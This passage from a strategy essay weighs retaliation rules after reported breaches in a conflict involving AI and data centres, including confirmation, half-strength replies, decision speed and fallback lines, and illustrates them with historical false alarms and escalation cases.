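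The simplest rule is to retaliate in full for every reported breach. This most strongly deters a deliberate breach, but it is disastrous after a false alarm. The accused side sees the retaliation as a new attack and answers it, as Germany did after the British raid on Berlin in 1940. The first side then takes this answer as proof that the original report was true. Szilard's method of settling accounts does not help here, because the accused side does not think it owes anything. If each blow is as heavy as the last, nothing in the rule brings the exchange to an end.

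A second rule is to retaliate only after confirming the report of a breach. If the check catches nine in ten false reports, the chance of going two years without a mistaken reprisal rises from 38 to about 91 per cent. If a real breach happens once every 200 months, about three in ten of the reports that pass the check would still be false.

A check on an apparent breach has to use evidence separate from the data that raised the alarm. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario by mistake. Officers looked at the data coming directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Having a second AI model check an alarm is little use if it reads the same corrupted data as the first.

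A third rule is to answer with less than the damage suffered. If each side replies with half, a false report of an attack that destroyed 100 units of compute leads to replies that destroy 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. The two sides' combined losses approach 100 units, about as much as the reported attack would have destroyed. But a reply that is too mild may not deter a breach. If destroying 100 units is worth as much to the attacker as 60 of its own, losing 50 won't deter it. The reply has to destroy more than 60 units, but fewer than 100 if the exchange is to die out.

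Governments may find it hard to stay in that range because they tend to overrate their own losses. A government that overrates its losses by 50 per cent and means to reply at 80 per cent of them will actually reply at 120 per cent of the true loss, and the exchange will grow. If it aims for 50 per cent, it will reply at 75 per cent, which is enough to deter this breach and lets the exchange die out.

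| Rule | Chance of a mistaken reprisal within two years | What follows a mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliate in full for every report** | 62% | An exchange with no natural end | One false report can end the limit |
| **Retaliate in full after confirmation** | 9% | An exchange with no natural end | The victim must survive the wait |
| **Answer every report with half** | 62% | An exchange that shrinks | Some breaches may pay |
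| **Answer with half after confirmation** | 9% | An exchange that shrinks | The victim must survive the wait, and some breaches may pay |

The last rule is the best general choice for a side that can safely wait. How long it can wait depends mainly on whether it could still retaliate after losing more of its forces. Szilard described how American bombers of the 1950s were to take off on warning but not continue into Russia unless further information appeared to confirm an attack. They had to take off on warning because a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. He expected that once both countries had rockets in bases that no attack could destroy, neither would need to reply instantly to an accident.

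Decisions at machine speed remove that time. If an enemy's AI system can disable a country's networks in seconds, a government that spends ten minutes checking the first report may lose the means to reply. It can let its own AI system decide, but then the enemy also has less time. Goldstein warns that fast AI decisions may force people to decide quickly too, and that errors increase with speed. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

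Financial markets have dealt with a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Enemies have no exchange to impose a pause on both sides, so each would have to build a delay into its own systems and trust the other to do the same.

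A government can safely automate more of its defence than of its retaliation. An AI system could disconnect a data centre or move a copy of the weights within seconds, and a mistake would waste an hour's work. People could then take longer to decide on any counter-attack. The two governments would also need a way to ask each other what had happened, so both should avoid attacking the cables and offices that their emergency link depends on.

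### After a real breach

A confirmed breach need not end all restraint. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) reprints Schelling's discussion of how restraint might continue even in a nuclear war. Each side would keep choosing its targets carefully and threatening worse, and would keep open ways to end the war "by something other than sheer exhaustion".

After a breach, the victim can try to restore the old line or stop at the next conspicuous one. Restoring the old line is more promising after a single, limited breach that the enemy disowns or regrets. Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, suggested rewarding people who report violations and treating the violations as the work of over-zealous subordinates. A government can accept that explanation even if it has doubts, because doing so lets the enemy return to the old line without admitting guilt.

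If the victim does retaliate, it should say that its reply closes the matter. In January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq in retaliation for the U.S. killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its foreign minister announced that Iran had "concluded" its response, and the United States did not retaliate militarily. The missiles had killed no Americans, which made it much easier for President Trump to stop.

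But when the enemy breaches a limit repeatedly and openly defends doing so, the victim may go on hoping to restore a line that the enemy no longer expects anyone to keep. In October 2026 Ukraine answered Russia's strikes on data centres in kind, but the strikes continued. By then the two sides needed another place to stop. The table lists a possible stopping place for each of the four limits.

| Broken limit | Next conspicuous line | Why it stands out |
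|---|---|---|
| **No physical attack** | No attack beyond the region where the fighting began | Both sides can see where attacks have landed |
| **No attack on people, in the strict form that nobody dies** | No attack on civilians | Both armies already teach this rule |
| **No attack beyond a territory** | The next coast or settled border | Both sides have it on their maps |
| **No first strike on data centres** | No attack on people | Killing differs in kind from wrecking a machine |

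American war games during the Cold War had two such thresholds. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, one participant recalled a strong tradition that American and Soviet troops should never shoot at each other, as well as the tradition that nuclear weapons were different from all others. A war that crossed the first threshold would still not have crossed the second. Players on the Soviet side were more willing to send East German troops into a confrontation than Soviet ones, and the games rarely came close to nuclear use.

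An announced fallback makes the first breach more likely, but it can still lower the overall risk of total war. Suppose the chance of a breach is 10 per cent and 60 per cent of breaches would lead to total war, for an overall risk of 6 per cent. If an announced fallback raises the chance of a breach to 15 per cent but only 20 per cent of breaches then lead to total war, the overall risk falls to 3 per cent. With 20 per cent of breaches escalating, the announcement would increase the overall risk only if it raised the chance of a breach above 30 per cent.

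A lull in attacks is the first sign that a fallback is holding, but a short lull is weak evidence. An enemy that attacks a type of target at random, about once every four days on average, has about a 5 per cent chance of not attacking it in a given twelve-day period. The enemy may also have run out of missiles. The lull is stronger evidence if the enemy keeps attacking hard on the permitted side of the line while leaving easy targets beyond it alone.

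The enemy's response to an accident is further evidence. If a stray drone crosses the new line and the enemy asks for an explanation, or replies once and stops, it probably wants the line to last. If it uses the accident to justify a new series of attacks, it may have been waiting for an excuse. Restraint after a serious defeat is even better evidence, because that is when the enemy has the strongest reason to cross the line.
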